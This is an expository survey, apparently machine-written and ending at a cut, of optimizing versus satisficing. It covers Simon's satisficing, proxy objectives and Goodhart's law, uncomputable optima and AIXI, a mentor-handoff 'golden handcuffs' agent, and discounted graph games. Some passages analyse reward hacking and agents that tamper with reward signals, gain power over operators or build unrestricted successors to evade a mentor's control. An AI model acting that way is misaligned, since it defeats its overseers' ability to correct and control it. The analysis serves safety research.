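# Optimizing versus satisficing: the computational gap and whether it makes agents safer

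## Optimizing, satisficing and the safety argument

An optimizer looks for the best available option, while a satisficer sets a standard in advance and takes any option that meets it. The distinction began in economics and psychology, but it also matters in computer science because finding the best option can take vastly more computation than finding an acceptable one. Some writers on AI safety hope to exploit this difference. If extreme solutions are both dangerous and hard to find, agents that accept a good enough option might be safer and use less computation.

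Suppose a delivery driver has 20 stops and an eight-hour shift. The driver can satisfice by finding an order of stops that fits into the shift, and almost any sensible order will do if the stops are close together. Optimizing means finding the shortest route. Twenty stops have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years to check them all. Better methods can solve the problem for 20 stops in seconds, but every known method that guarantees the shortest route on any map has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of stops.

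### The terms

An optimizer, or maximizer, is an agent or algorithm that seeks the option with the highest value under its objective. For the driver, fewer minutes means a higher value. A satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches a set threshold. Its task is the threshold problem, which is to decide whether any option reaches a given value and, if so, to find one.

An option is ε-optimal if its value lies within a chosen margin ε of the best possible value. Suppose a driver's shortest route takes 437 minutes and the shift lasts 480. Every route that fits the shift is then ε-optimal for ε = 43 minutes. The driver can check that a route fits the shift by adding up its legs. Checking that a route is within 43 minutes of the best is harder, because the driver must first know something about how long the shortest route takes.

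An agent's options can be policies as well as single acts. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "take the bridge, or the ring road if the bridge is closed". The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of situations. Ten situations with two possible responses each allow 1,024 policies, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

An optimum can be out of reach because finding it is either uncomputable or intractable. A problem is uncomputable if no program solves it, however long the program runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle, but computer scientists believe or have proved that the time needed grows too fast with the size of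 the input. Too fast usually means faster than any polynomial. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a route of at most 480 minutes?" belongs to NP, because anyone given such a route can add up the minutes. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. The route question is NP-complete if the map and the time limit can be anything. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard,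 which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### Simon's case for good enough

The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every alternative, can work out what follows from each, and ranks all the results on one scale. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. The paper proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity real organisms have. Simon named the strategy in a second paper in 1956.

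In Simon's simplest example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, so each offer is either satisfactory or not. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, even though the seller would prefer the second. Simon gave two justifications for ignoring this difference. Offers usually arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. And if extra money matters less and less above a certain point, a threshold approximates the seller's real preferences well enough.

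In chess the savings are much larger. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. A player who looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, can ignore nearly all of them. Simon tried this on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Satisficing still requires someone to set the threshold. In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that maximizes the expected proceeds of the house sale. On each day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing optimally. Calculating it requires nearly complete information about the offers that will come on all later days. A seller who picks a price and adjusts it as offers come in needs almost none of this information. So satisficing saves computation only if setting the threshold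 takes little computation, as when it comes from habit, a rule or the length of a shift.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), added a distinction that bears directly on AI. A decision maker who cannot optimize in the real world can either simplify the model until its exact optimum is computable, or keep a realistic model and accept a good-enough answer. Simon had helped a company use the first approach to smooth production under uncertain demand. The full problem required far too much computation, but assuming that all costs are quadratic reduces the optimal rule to a simple linear formula, and the only information it requires about future sales is their expected value. The formula is optimal for the simplified model but at best satisfactory for the actual factory. Simon held that neither approach is better in general.

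In Simon's argument, the satisficer stops early because searching further would take too much effort, and safety plays no part. But an objective written for an AI agent is also a simplified model, in this case of what the designers want, so an exact optimum of that model may be a poor result in the real world.

### Why the optimum of a proxy may be dangerous

A proxy objective is the objective an agent is given, which only approximates what its designers want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. It can leave the junction in four states:

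| State | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right in three states out of four, and a maximizer still chooses the crash.

Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as a process with an adjustable power k. At k = 0 it leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states close to the maximum. One such process multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that state, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the four railway states start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0. At k = 10 the crash has a probability of 70%, and expected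 human value is 0.26, falling toward zero as k grows.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where humans regard no state as perfect, an error about a single state can make the worst outcome a proxy's optimum. To rule this out, the proxy would have to be right about every state, and a world of only twenty switches has more than a million. In their continuous model, where values vary smoothly over the states of the world, some proxy has the worst outcome as its optimum however small the allowed error. These proofs establish that such proxies exist, but they do not show that training tends to produce them. The continuous proof adds a thin spike of value at the worst point, which Cross and colleagues concede is not a natural thing for an agent to learn.

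A more ordinary mistake can have the same effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an example with a neutral state, a stepping stone that gives a reward of −1 per visit, and a goal that gives a large reward M. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to the neutral state and waits there for a long time. The best policy is to cross the stepping stone to the goal whenever possible. But a proxy might give the stepping stone a reward of M/20, because people who want the goal also approve of progress towards it. If M is large and the wait long enough, the agent then gets the most proxy reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. This error is also likely, because in the paper's model a standard way of learning rewards from human choices makes it whenever people choose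 with future benefits in mind.

Whether more optimization helps or hurts seems to depend on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent theorems about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme discrepancies between proxy and goal, selecting hard on the proxy keeps selecting good options. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top-scoring options are increasingly those with the largest errors. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Strong optimization pushes a model towards such outputs, where the score mostly tracks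 superficial signs of quality.

The theorems cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which regime an AI system is in, since that would require a formal description of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. This seems right, but not knowing the regime also makes it hard to say where the limit should be.

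*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the broadest result. It considers an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy defined over outcomes. To keep such an agent above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designers want. D typically grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. To define p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments; p is the highest such average for any outcome. When p is tiny, the designers must in effect supply a huge list of safe outcomes so that at least one is attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that each outcome would take terabytes to specify and that the list would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

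The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption because human preferences have a lot of structure. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and the paper argues that the bound is still impractically large.

Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint does better than uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the restraint is a penalty for moving away from the uninformed starting point.

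### The safety case in premises

Put together with Simon's observation about cost, these results suggest an argument:

1. Any objective that designers can give an agent is a proxy for what they want.
2. Options at or near the optimum of a proxy are often harmful.
3. Options that merely reach a moderate threshold on the proxy are usually acceptable.
4. For many problems that matter, the optimum is uncomputable or intractable, while reaching a moderate threshold is cheap.

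Two arguments with different conclusions need to be distinguished, though the names used here are not standard. The barrier argument is that computational hardness protects us because agents cannot reach the harmful optimum. It rests on premises 1, 2 and the first half of 4, and would apply even to an agent trying its best to maximize. The competitiveness argument is that good-enough agents can compete with optimizers because their task requires less computation. It needs premise 3 and both halves of premise 4, and covers only agents deliberately built to satisfice.

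The weak point of the barrier argument is that an agent that cannot reach the optimum may still reach something harmful. At k = 10 the railway agent is still some way from a perfect maximizer, yet it crashes the trains seven times out of ten. An agent that finds an ε-optimal option with little computation may do nearly as much damage as one that finds the exact optimum. The 2026 theorem of Marklund and colleagues is probably the closest to formal support for the argument, because it places the danger in extraordinary competence, but it compares full maximization with no information at all. Goldilocks' Law puts something useful between these extremes, but there the designers choose the amount of restraint, and computational hardness might not stop an agent at the same point.

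The problem with the cost argument is premise 3. If the railway agent has a threshold of 0.7 on its own values, three states pass, including the crash. An agent that picks among the three at random crashes the trains one time in three. This is better than the maximizer, which always crashes them, but the improvement comes entirely from the random choice, since the threshold excludes nothing dangerous. Commercial pressure may also push the threshold up. In Simon's account, a satisficer's standard, which psychologists call its aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A company whose agents reach their targets easily has a strong incentive to raise those targets.

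### Why no gap can hold at every threshold

Premise 4 also faces an objection from computer science, independent of safety. A program that can quickly solve the threshold problem for every threshold can also quickly find the optimum by binary search.

Suppose the driver knows only that the shortest route takes a whole number of minutes between 0 and 1,023. A program can answer the question "is there a route of at most T minutes?" for any T, and it supplies a route if the answer is yes. The driver starts in the middle and asks about 511. The answer is yes, which leaves 0 to 511. The answer for 255 is no, which leaves 256 to 511. The next questions are 383 (no), 447 (yes), 415 (no), 431 (no), 439 (yes), 435 (no), 437 (yes) and 436 (no). After ten questions only 437 remains, and the route that came with the last "yes" is a shortest route.

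Ten questions always suffice here, because each one halves the range and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Doubling the range adds one question, and a range of a billion values needs only 30. If every threshold question takes polynomial time, so does the whole search, as long as the values are whole numbers of reasonable length. Optimizing then takes a few dozen rounds of satisficing, which isn't enough to make a tractable problem intractable.

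Repeated satisficing can approach the optimum, as one of Simon's own examples shows. Linear programming is the task of choosing quantities, such as outputs of steel, within limits expressed as linear inequalities. Simon pointed out that a planner who wants only a sufficient payoff can add that requirement as one more inequality and test whether any plan satisfies them all. The planner can then repeat the test with a higher or lower requirement and close in on the optimal plan. Raising and lowering an aspiration level does much the same thing informally. In the lecture, Simon allowed that in the long run such adjustment might even amount to optimal choice, taking the costs of search into account.

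So there can be no general law that satisficing is easy and optimizing is hard. A gap can exist only for particular thresholds or particular senses of satisficing, and finding out which requires looking at actual problems. The simplest possibility is a fixed, generous threshold. A method that reliably finds routes of at most 480 minutes may be useless for deciding whether there are routes of at most 437 and 436 minutes, the two questions that settle the optimum.

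Another possibility is a satisficer that can find good options but cannot show that none exist. Binary search needs a reliable "no" to discard half the range. When a rule of thumb that often finds a short route returns nothing, the driver cannot tell whether no such route exists or the rule missed it.

The scale of values may also have no smallest step. If values can be any real number between 0 and 1, ten questions narrow the optimum to an interval of width 1/1,024, and further questions keep shrinking that interval but may never reduce it to a single value. A program might then find an ε-optimal option for every ε above zero and still never find an exact optimum.

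Instead of a fixed score, "good enough" can mean a random choice from the better part of ordinary behaviour, as in a quantilizer, or the best program that a limited machine can run, as in bounded optimality. Binary search over scores does not show how hard either of these is to achieve.

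## Uncomputable optima: a continuous function and the AIXI agent

Even for a curve with two dips, an exact optimum can be uncomputable, while ε-optimal points are easy to find. The same difficulty arises in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, where it bears on whether settling for a nearly optimal solution makes an agent safer.

### A curve with two wells

A curve made of straight line segments starts at height 0 at x = −2, drops to −1 at x = −1 and climbs back to 0 at x = 0. It then drops to −(1 + a) at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. If a is positive, the lowest point is at the bottom of the right well, at x = 1. If a is negative, it is at the bottom of the left well, at x = −1. If a is zero, the two wells are equally deep.

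Now let a depend on a computer program p that takes no input:

- If p halts after n steps with output 0, then a = 2⁻ⁿ.
- If p halts after n steps with output 1, then a = −2⁻ⁿ.
- If p never halts, or halts with some other output, then a = 0.

A program can easily calculate a to any accuracy. For an error below 1/1,000, it runs p for ten steps. If p has halted by then, p's output and step count give a exactly. If p is still running, a lies between −1/2,048 and 1/2,048, so 0 is close enough. The minimum value of the curve is −(1 + a) if a is positive and −1 otherwise, so a program can calculate it to any accuracy too.

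However, no program can find the location of the minimum for every p. Suppose a program S could take the code of any p and always report a deepest well. A standard construction then gives a program D that runs S on D's own code. If S reports the right well, D outputs 1, which makes the right well shallower. If S reports the left well, D outputs 0, which makes the right well deeper. Either way, S reports the shallower well, so S cannot exist.

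Finding a point whose value is within ε of the minimum takes very little computation. For ε = 1/1,000, running p for ten steps is again enough. If p has halted by then, we know which well is deeper. If it hasn't, the depths differ by less than ε, so the bottom of either well is within ε of the minimum.

In this example, a program can even solve the threshold problem for every rational threshold. The left well always contains a point at height −1, which satisfies any threshold of −1 or higher. For a lower threshold, such as −1.001, only the right well could be deep enough, and running p for ten steps settles whether it is. Binary search therefore converges to the minimum value. But if p runs forever, no round of the search establishes that the wells tie, so a program that waits for certainty before picking a well never picks one.

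All of the difficulty comes from possible ties. If a is guaranteed to be nonzero, p must halt, so a program can wait for it to halt and then read off the deeper well. For any single p, a one-line program can print the correct answer, "left" or "right", but no one program works for every p.

Even a single computable function may have no computable optimum point. Huffmann and Boche (2025) credit this result to the logician Ernst Specker in *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, and they prove a related result about lossy compression. A program can usually calculate the lowest data rate that keeps errors below a given level, but in general no program can calculate the encoding probabilities that achieve this rate.

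### When the best solution jumps

The two wells are a case of a general theorem by Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, where "optimizer" means the best solution and not an agent that looks for it. The theorem concerns problems with a parameter, such as a in the example. It applies if two groups of parameter values meet these conditions:

- The groups have no member in common, but they come arbitrarily close to each other.
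- The best solutions for one group are always at least a distance κ from the best solutions for the other.
- A computable, continuous path leads from one group into the other and crosses over at a single point.
- Given a best solution from either group, a program can tell which group it belongs to. (If a program can do this from the parameter itself, a stronger version of the theorem follows.)

Under these conditions, no program can compute the best solution from the parameter, or even approximate it with a guaranteed error below κ/2. In the two-well example, the groups are the negative and positive values of a. Their best solutions are x = −1 and x = 1, so κ is 2 and no program can guarantee an error below 1.

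The proof shows how a method for finding best solutions could be used to solve the halting problem. It defines a parameter that moves towards the crossing point in ever smaller steps while some program runs. Like a, this parameter is easy to calculate to any accuracy. If the program halts, the parameter stops just short of the crossing point, inside one of the groups; otherwise it ends up exactly at the crossing point. Because the groups' solutions are κ apart, the best solution at the crossing point must be at least κ/2 away from the best solutions of one group. If the parameter approaches from that group's side, the distance between its best solution and the one at the crossing point shows whether the program halts.

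One of the paper's applications is choosing a portfolio. Suppose there are two stocks, and the second always returns α times as much as the first. An investor who wants the highest expected logarithmic growth should put everything into the first stock if α is below 1 and into the second if it is above 1. At α = 1, every split is equally good. Lee and colleagues conclude that no program can find the best portfolio for every market, or even approximate it closely enough to guarantee holding mostly the right stock. A well-known algorithm from 1984 converges to a best portfolio, but no program can decide in general when the algorithm is close enough to stop.

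But the theorem measures error by the distance between portfolios, not by the money lost. At α = 1.001, an investor who holds the wrong stock loses about 0.1% per period, so one who only wants growth within 1% of the best can ignore the problem.

Lee and colleagues get a similar result for training a neural network with three hidden units. On data sets of at least 14 examples, no program is guaranteed to find weights within a distance of 4 of those that minimize the training error. They point out that this result concerns the weights, not the function the network computes. Quite different weights may give nearly as low a training error.

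All these results also depend on allowing the parameters to be any computable real number, which a program can access only through increasingly accurate approximations. If α is given as the fraction 1,001/1,000, a program can compare it with 1 directly. So the theorem does not show that ordinary portfolio software fails on ordinary inputs.

*Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*, a follow-up by Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025), starts from the fact that one program can calculate the minimum value of every computable continuous function on a given box. A simple method is to lay a grid over the box, fine enough that neighbouring points differ in value by less than the permitted error ε, and take the grid point with the lowest value. That point is ε-optimal, so a program can find an ε-optimal point for every ε above zero. This may still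 take an enormous amount of computation, since a grid with 100 points per axis has 10²⁰ points when the problem has ten variables.

If the minimum lies at a single point, a program can calculate that point too. If it lies at several, a program may not be able to find one. The paper's first example is a function of two variables, x₁ and x₂. For a fixed x₂, the best x₁ is 1 if x₂ is negative, −1 if x₂ is positive, and any value from −1 to 1 if x₂ is 0. No program can find a best x₁ for every x₂, even if an error just below 1 is allowed.

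This affects a popular family of methods that improve one variable at a time. With exact steps, such a method would solve the example in at most two rounds, but no program can carry out those steps. The problem itself is trivial, because the point (0, 0) is a minimum. The impossible step also matters little. Choosing wrongly between 1 and −1 raises the value by exactly the size of x₂, and the choice is hardest when x₂ is close to zero.

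In a second example, Boche and colleagues describe a function for which the one-variable-at-a-time method converges only to uncomputable minimum points, even though computable ones, including (0, 0) again, lie between them. The choice of method can therefore prevent us from computing an optimum even when the problem has a computable one.

### AIXI and the levels of uncomputability

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an account of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in an unknown world. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, along with some whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Each environment has a starting weight, typically 2⁻ᵏ if its shortest description takes k bits, so simpler environments count for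 more. AIXI updates these weights as it learns and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

No computer can run AIXI, but some uncomputable problems are further from being computable than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how uncomputable they are. Computable problems, for which a program eventually gives a correct answer and stops, are at the bottom.

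The limit computable problems are one level up. A program can give a provisional answer to such a problem and revise it. Its answers eventually settle on the correct one, but in general nobody can tell when it has made its last revision. For the halting problem, for example, the program can answer "no" while the program it is checking runs, and switch to "yes" if that program halts.

Some problems one level higher, such as whether a program halts on every input, would require this kind of revision even on a machine that could look up the answer to every halting question. The machine could answer "yes" until it found an input on which the program runs forever, then switch to "no". A problem's level corresponds to its logical form. A program halts on a given input if there is a step at which it stops, and it halts on every input if, for every input, there is such a step. Each further alternation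 between "for every" and "there is" can raise a problem's level.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, placed AIXI on this scale. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since this is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Researchers can then treat the ideal as an algorithm that gives better answers the longer it runs. Their main results are:

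| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a known, computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

In both rows, accepting a loss of up to ε lowers the bound by one level.

An optimal policy can be uncomputable even when the agent knows its environment, for the same reason as in the two-wells example. Suppose the agent sees the code number of a program p and must choose between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + a/2, where a depends on p as before. A program can simulate this environment. But a computable optimal policy would have to pick a best lever for every p, and a program like D would be a counterexample to any such policy. An ε-optimal policy can run p for a few steps and choose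 a lever based on the result.

The general method for finding an ε-optimal policy in a known environment is to look far enough ahead that all later rewards together are worth less than ε/2, and to evaluate every possible sequence of actions and responses up to that point. This is computable but rarely practical. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it and ε is 0.01, the agent must look 528 steps ahead. With two actions and two possible responses per step, there are about 10³¹⁸ such sequences.

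The row for AIXI depends on a correction to the original definition of value, which counted only rewards in futures that continue forever. Some of AIXI's candidate environments can end. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the second gives almost no reward and lets the environment continue forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter replaced that definition with a recursive one that counts every reward the agent receives. The change also lowered both bounds by one level.

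The table's entries are upper bounds, and for AIXI they may exaggerate the gap. Under the recursive definition, Leike and Hutter show that some versions of AIXI are at least as hard as the halting problem, but they prove the same lower bound for some ε-optimal versions. They do prove a separation for the broader class of environments that AIXI considers. In some of these, an agent that knows its environment has no limit computable optimal policy, but in all of them it has a limit computable ε-optimal one.

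### Ties, and why AIXI is uncomputable

The extra level for exact optimality comes from ties between actions. Suppose a program can calculate the values of going left and going right to any accuracy. More accurate estimates will eventually separate the values if they differ, but if they are equal, the program can never determine whether there is a tie or a very small difference. Either action would be fine in a tie, but the program cannot guarantee that its choice is optimal until it has ruled out that the other action is better.

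An ε-optimal agent estimates each value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the higher estimate. At worst, it has overrated the chosen action by ε/2 and underrated the other by ε/2, so it loses at most ε. It never has to find out whether the values are equal. The same argument works one level up, where a program can only approach the values by revising its estimates, so both rows of the table have the same pattern.

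AIXI has a second problem, which remains even if ties never occur. Leike and Hutter prove by a diagonal argument that AIXI is uncomputable whatever programming language defines its weights:

1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy.
2. Build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and 1 forever after the agent first deviates.
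3. This environment is computable, so it is among those that AIXI considers, with some positive weight w.
4. AIXI, following its own policy, receives nothing but zeros. It learns from this, and its expected reward for continuing eventually falls below w.
5. Deviating would pay 1 forever in this environment, whose weight has not fallen because it has predicted every reward correctly. The expected reward for deviating is therefore at least w.
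6. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it deviates. But then the program did not compute AIXI's policy after all.

If w is 1/1,000, for example, the contradiction occurs once AIXI expects less than 1/1,000 from carrying on. The argument does not directly rule out a computable ε-optimal AIXI, because the guaranteed gain from deviating may be smaller than ε.

Another theorem shows that ε-optimality can also be uncomputable, at least for some versions of AIXI. The construction starts with an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture until a signal encoding the number of a program appears. The agent must then choose between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends and gives no more reward.

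Leike and Hutter define a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of 1/8. If the program halts, the risky action is better by 1/2 in this environment, which contributes 1/4 to the difference in expected value. If the program does not halt, the safe action is better by the same amount. The usual mixture can reduce this difference by at most 1/8, so the difference is always at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose correctly every time, so its choices solve the halting problem.

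Even a version of AIXI that only has to come within ε = 1/9 of optimal can be as uncomputable as the halting problem. The threshold matters because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any policy would satisfy an ε above 1. The result also depends on an unusual choice of weights. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that the diagonal argument covers every universal machine that could define the weights but only exact optimality, while the theorem about ε-optimal agents is stronger but relies on one specially built machine. Exact planning can also be undecidable in much simpler models where an agent sees only part of its surroundings.

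### What an ε-optimal agent still does

The barrier argument is that hardness might keep agents away from harmful optima. These results give it little support, because the hard part is separating options whose values are so close that the difference hardly matters to the agent. If a harmful option beats every harmless one by a clear margin, a program that can estimate the values will find it. In the two-well example, a difference of 1/4 in depth shows up after two steps of p.

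Under the ε = 1/9 theorem, every computer stays some distance from the optimum, but the guaranteed losses occur on halting puzzles. An agent could fail those puzzles and still be very good at tampering with its reward signal or gaining power over its operators.

The "good enough" agent in the proof is still an approximate maximizer, because it estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. This is a problem for the argument that good-enough agents can compete because their task takes less computation. In the railway example, the crash has a proxy value of 1.0 and the next-best state has 0.9, so an agent with ε = 0.05 has to crash the trains, just as an exact maximizer does.

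A larger ε would permit the agent to leave the trains alone, but the definition does not require it to. The gain in computability does not require a large ε, since one millionth is enough to avoid the ties. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, without raising the level of the problem. The agent's expected reward then converges to the optimum, and they call the limitation to ε-optimal policies "not very restrictive". This is welcome for someone who wants a capable agent, but it suggests that the limitation does not provide safety.

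### Safety from pessimism and a mentor

A different modification of AIXI does come with a safety theorem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that expects very bad outcomes from unfamiliar situations and hands control to a trusted policy, called a mentor, when its expectations fall too low. A mentor can be a human operator or an AI system.

The true rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers environments where a reward can be as low as −L, with L a large number. An agent that has received good rewards for a long time then has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. At each step, it acts as follows:

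- If the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
- Otherwise, with a small and slowly falling probability, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.
- The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The agent is pessimistic about new situations because it considers an enormous range of environments. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophic action. Some candidate environments behave normally until E happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Past experience cannot rule them out. If they hold 1/1,000 of the total weight, the agent's expected value after E is at most 0.999 − L/1,000. With L = 1,999, this bound is −1, which is low enough to trigger the handover.

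This is also why the agent avoids causing E. If every available action has a value of −1 or less, a mentor is already in control. If some action has a higher value, the agent prefers it to the action that causes E.

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event E from the history of actions, observations and rewards. By the theorem, there is a constant C, the same for all events, such that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the maximizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor does, so if the mentors never cause E, neither does the agent.

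The guarantee requires that a program can recognize the event and that its description is short enough for the chosen L. The mentors must also be safe, including when they take over in situations that the maximizing part of the agent has created. A separate theorem about performance also assumes that the true environment is among the candidates and never gives a negative reward. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps.

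The size of L is a serious difficulty because each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the theorem requires. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of more than 10³⁰, even before accounting for the constant C, and 100 bits is very little for describing "a catastrophe". Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how often the agent will hand over control because of low expectations, but this limit grows in proportion to L, so with an L of 10³⁰ it is almost no constraint over any realistic period of time.

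Learning from the mentors is also slow. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, the paper's schedule leaves mentors in control for about 70% of steps around step one million and about a quarter around step one billion, though their share falls to zero in the long run.

The agent's threshold of −1 determines when it must give up control. Above that value it maximizes without restraint, so it is not a satisficer. Its safety also does not come from an easier computational task, because the agent is uncomputable and no program can decide in general whether its handover condition holds. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that machine-learning methods might approximate the agent, and they call for experiments on how much its pessimism reduces performance.

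They acknowledge two further weaknesses. The agent cannot distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty, so it may also avoid good results that its mentors could never achieve. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later takes over the original agent may be unable to stop that successor.

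## Graph games with discounted costs: a measured gap

In some two-player games on graphs, a program can check whether a player can meet a fixed threshold much faster than it can compute the exact optimum. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, proved time bounds for both tasks and timed them on about 290 games. They also showed how to combine a good-enough strategy with explicit rules about what a player must or must not do.

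### A game with three states

Two players move a token between the states of a directed graph with states V and moves E. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses the next move whenever the token is there. Every move has a whole-number cost, and the game never ends. One player tries to keep the total cost low, and the other tries to raise it.

Engineers use such games to plan for machines in unpredictable surroundings. The machine is one player, and the engineers treat everything it can't control as its opponent. *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* (Bansal, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must patrol a grid, avoid another moving robot and never let its battery run out.

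If the moves cost w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, the total is the discounted sum w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …, where the discount factor d is greater than 1. With d = 2, each cost counts half as much as the one before.

The optimization problem is to find the lowest total that the cost-minimizing player can guarantee against every opponent. The satisficing problem starts from a threshold v and asks whether this player has a strategy that keeps the total at or below v, whatever the opponent does. (Bansal and colleagues also cover totals strictly below v, and the same questions for the other player.)

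Here is a small example with d = 2:

| Token at | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Robot | To the gate (cost 1) or to the lab (cost 0) |
| Gate | Opponent | Keep the robot waiting at the gate (cost 1) or send it back to the hall (cost 2) |
| Lab | Robot | Back to the hall (cost 3) |

A robot that starts in the hall and always goes through the lab incurs costs of 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, for a discounted total of 2, which is optimal. If it always goes to the gate, the opponent does best by sending it straight back. The robot then incurs costs of 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, for a discounted total of 8/3.

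### Value iteration

The standard way to find the optimal cost is value iteration, which computes the optimal cost of a one-move game, uses the result to compute that of a two-move game, and so on. In each round, the owner of a state picks the move with the best sum of the move's cost and 1/d times the next state's value in the shorter game. For the hall, the first five values are 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.875, and later values approach 2 but never reach it.

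A program can still stop after finitely many rounds. If μ is the largest cost of any move, the moves after the first k can change the total by at most μ/((d − 1)dᵏ⁻¹). The optimal cost is also a fraction with a bounded denominator, because some optimal play follows a path into a loop and repeats no state until the loop closes. For a whole-number d, the denominator is at most (d^|V| − 1)·d^|V|, where |V| is the number of states.

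In the example, this limit is 7 × 8 = 56, so two different candidates for the optimal cost are at least 1/56² = 1/3,136 apart. After 16 rounds the remaining uncertainty is smaller than that, and 2 is the only candidate left.

In general, about 4|V| rounds are enough when d is a whole number. Bansal and colleagues also construct graphs with two loops where the worse loop looks better until many rounds have passed, so in the worst case the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to |V|. Each round goes through all |E| moves, so the total is about |V|·|E| arithmetic operations. The fractions get longer with every round, so exact arithmetic on them raises the total time to |V|²·|E|, up to logarithmic factors.

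Value iteration can also check a threshold, stopping as soon as the threshold falls outside the range of possible optimal costs. In the example, checking a threshold of 3 takes three rounds, while checking 2.001 takes eleven. Since nobody knows the optimum in advance, it is hard to predict how long a check will take, and in the worst case it takes as long as full optimization.

### Keeping track of the budget

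The faster method treats the threshold as a budget. Suppose the robot has a budget of b and makes a move that costs a, leaving b − a. Measured from the next step, every remaining cost counts d times as much, so the new budget is d(b − a). Bansal and colleagues track the same quantity with a different sign and scale, and call it the recoverable gap.

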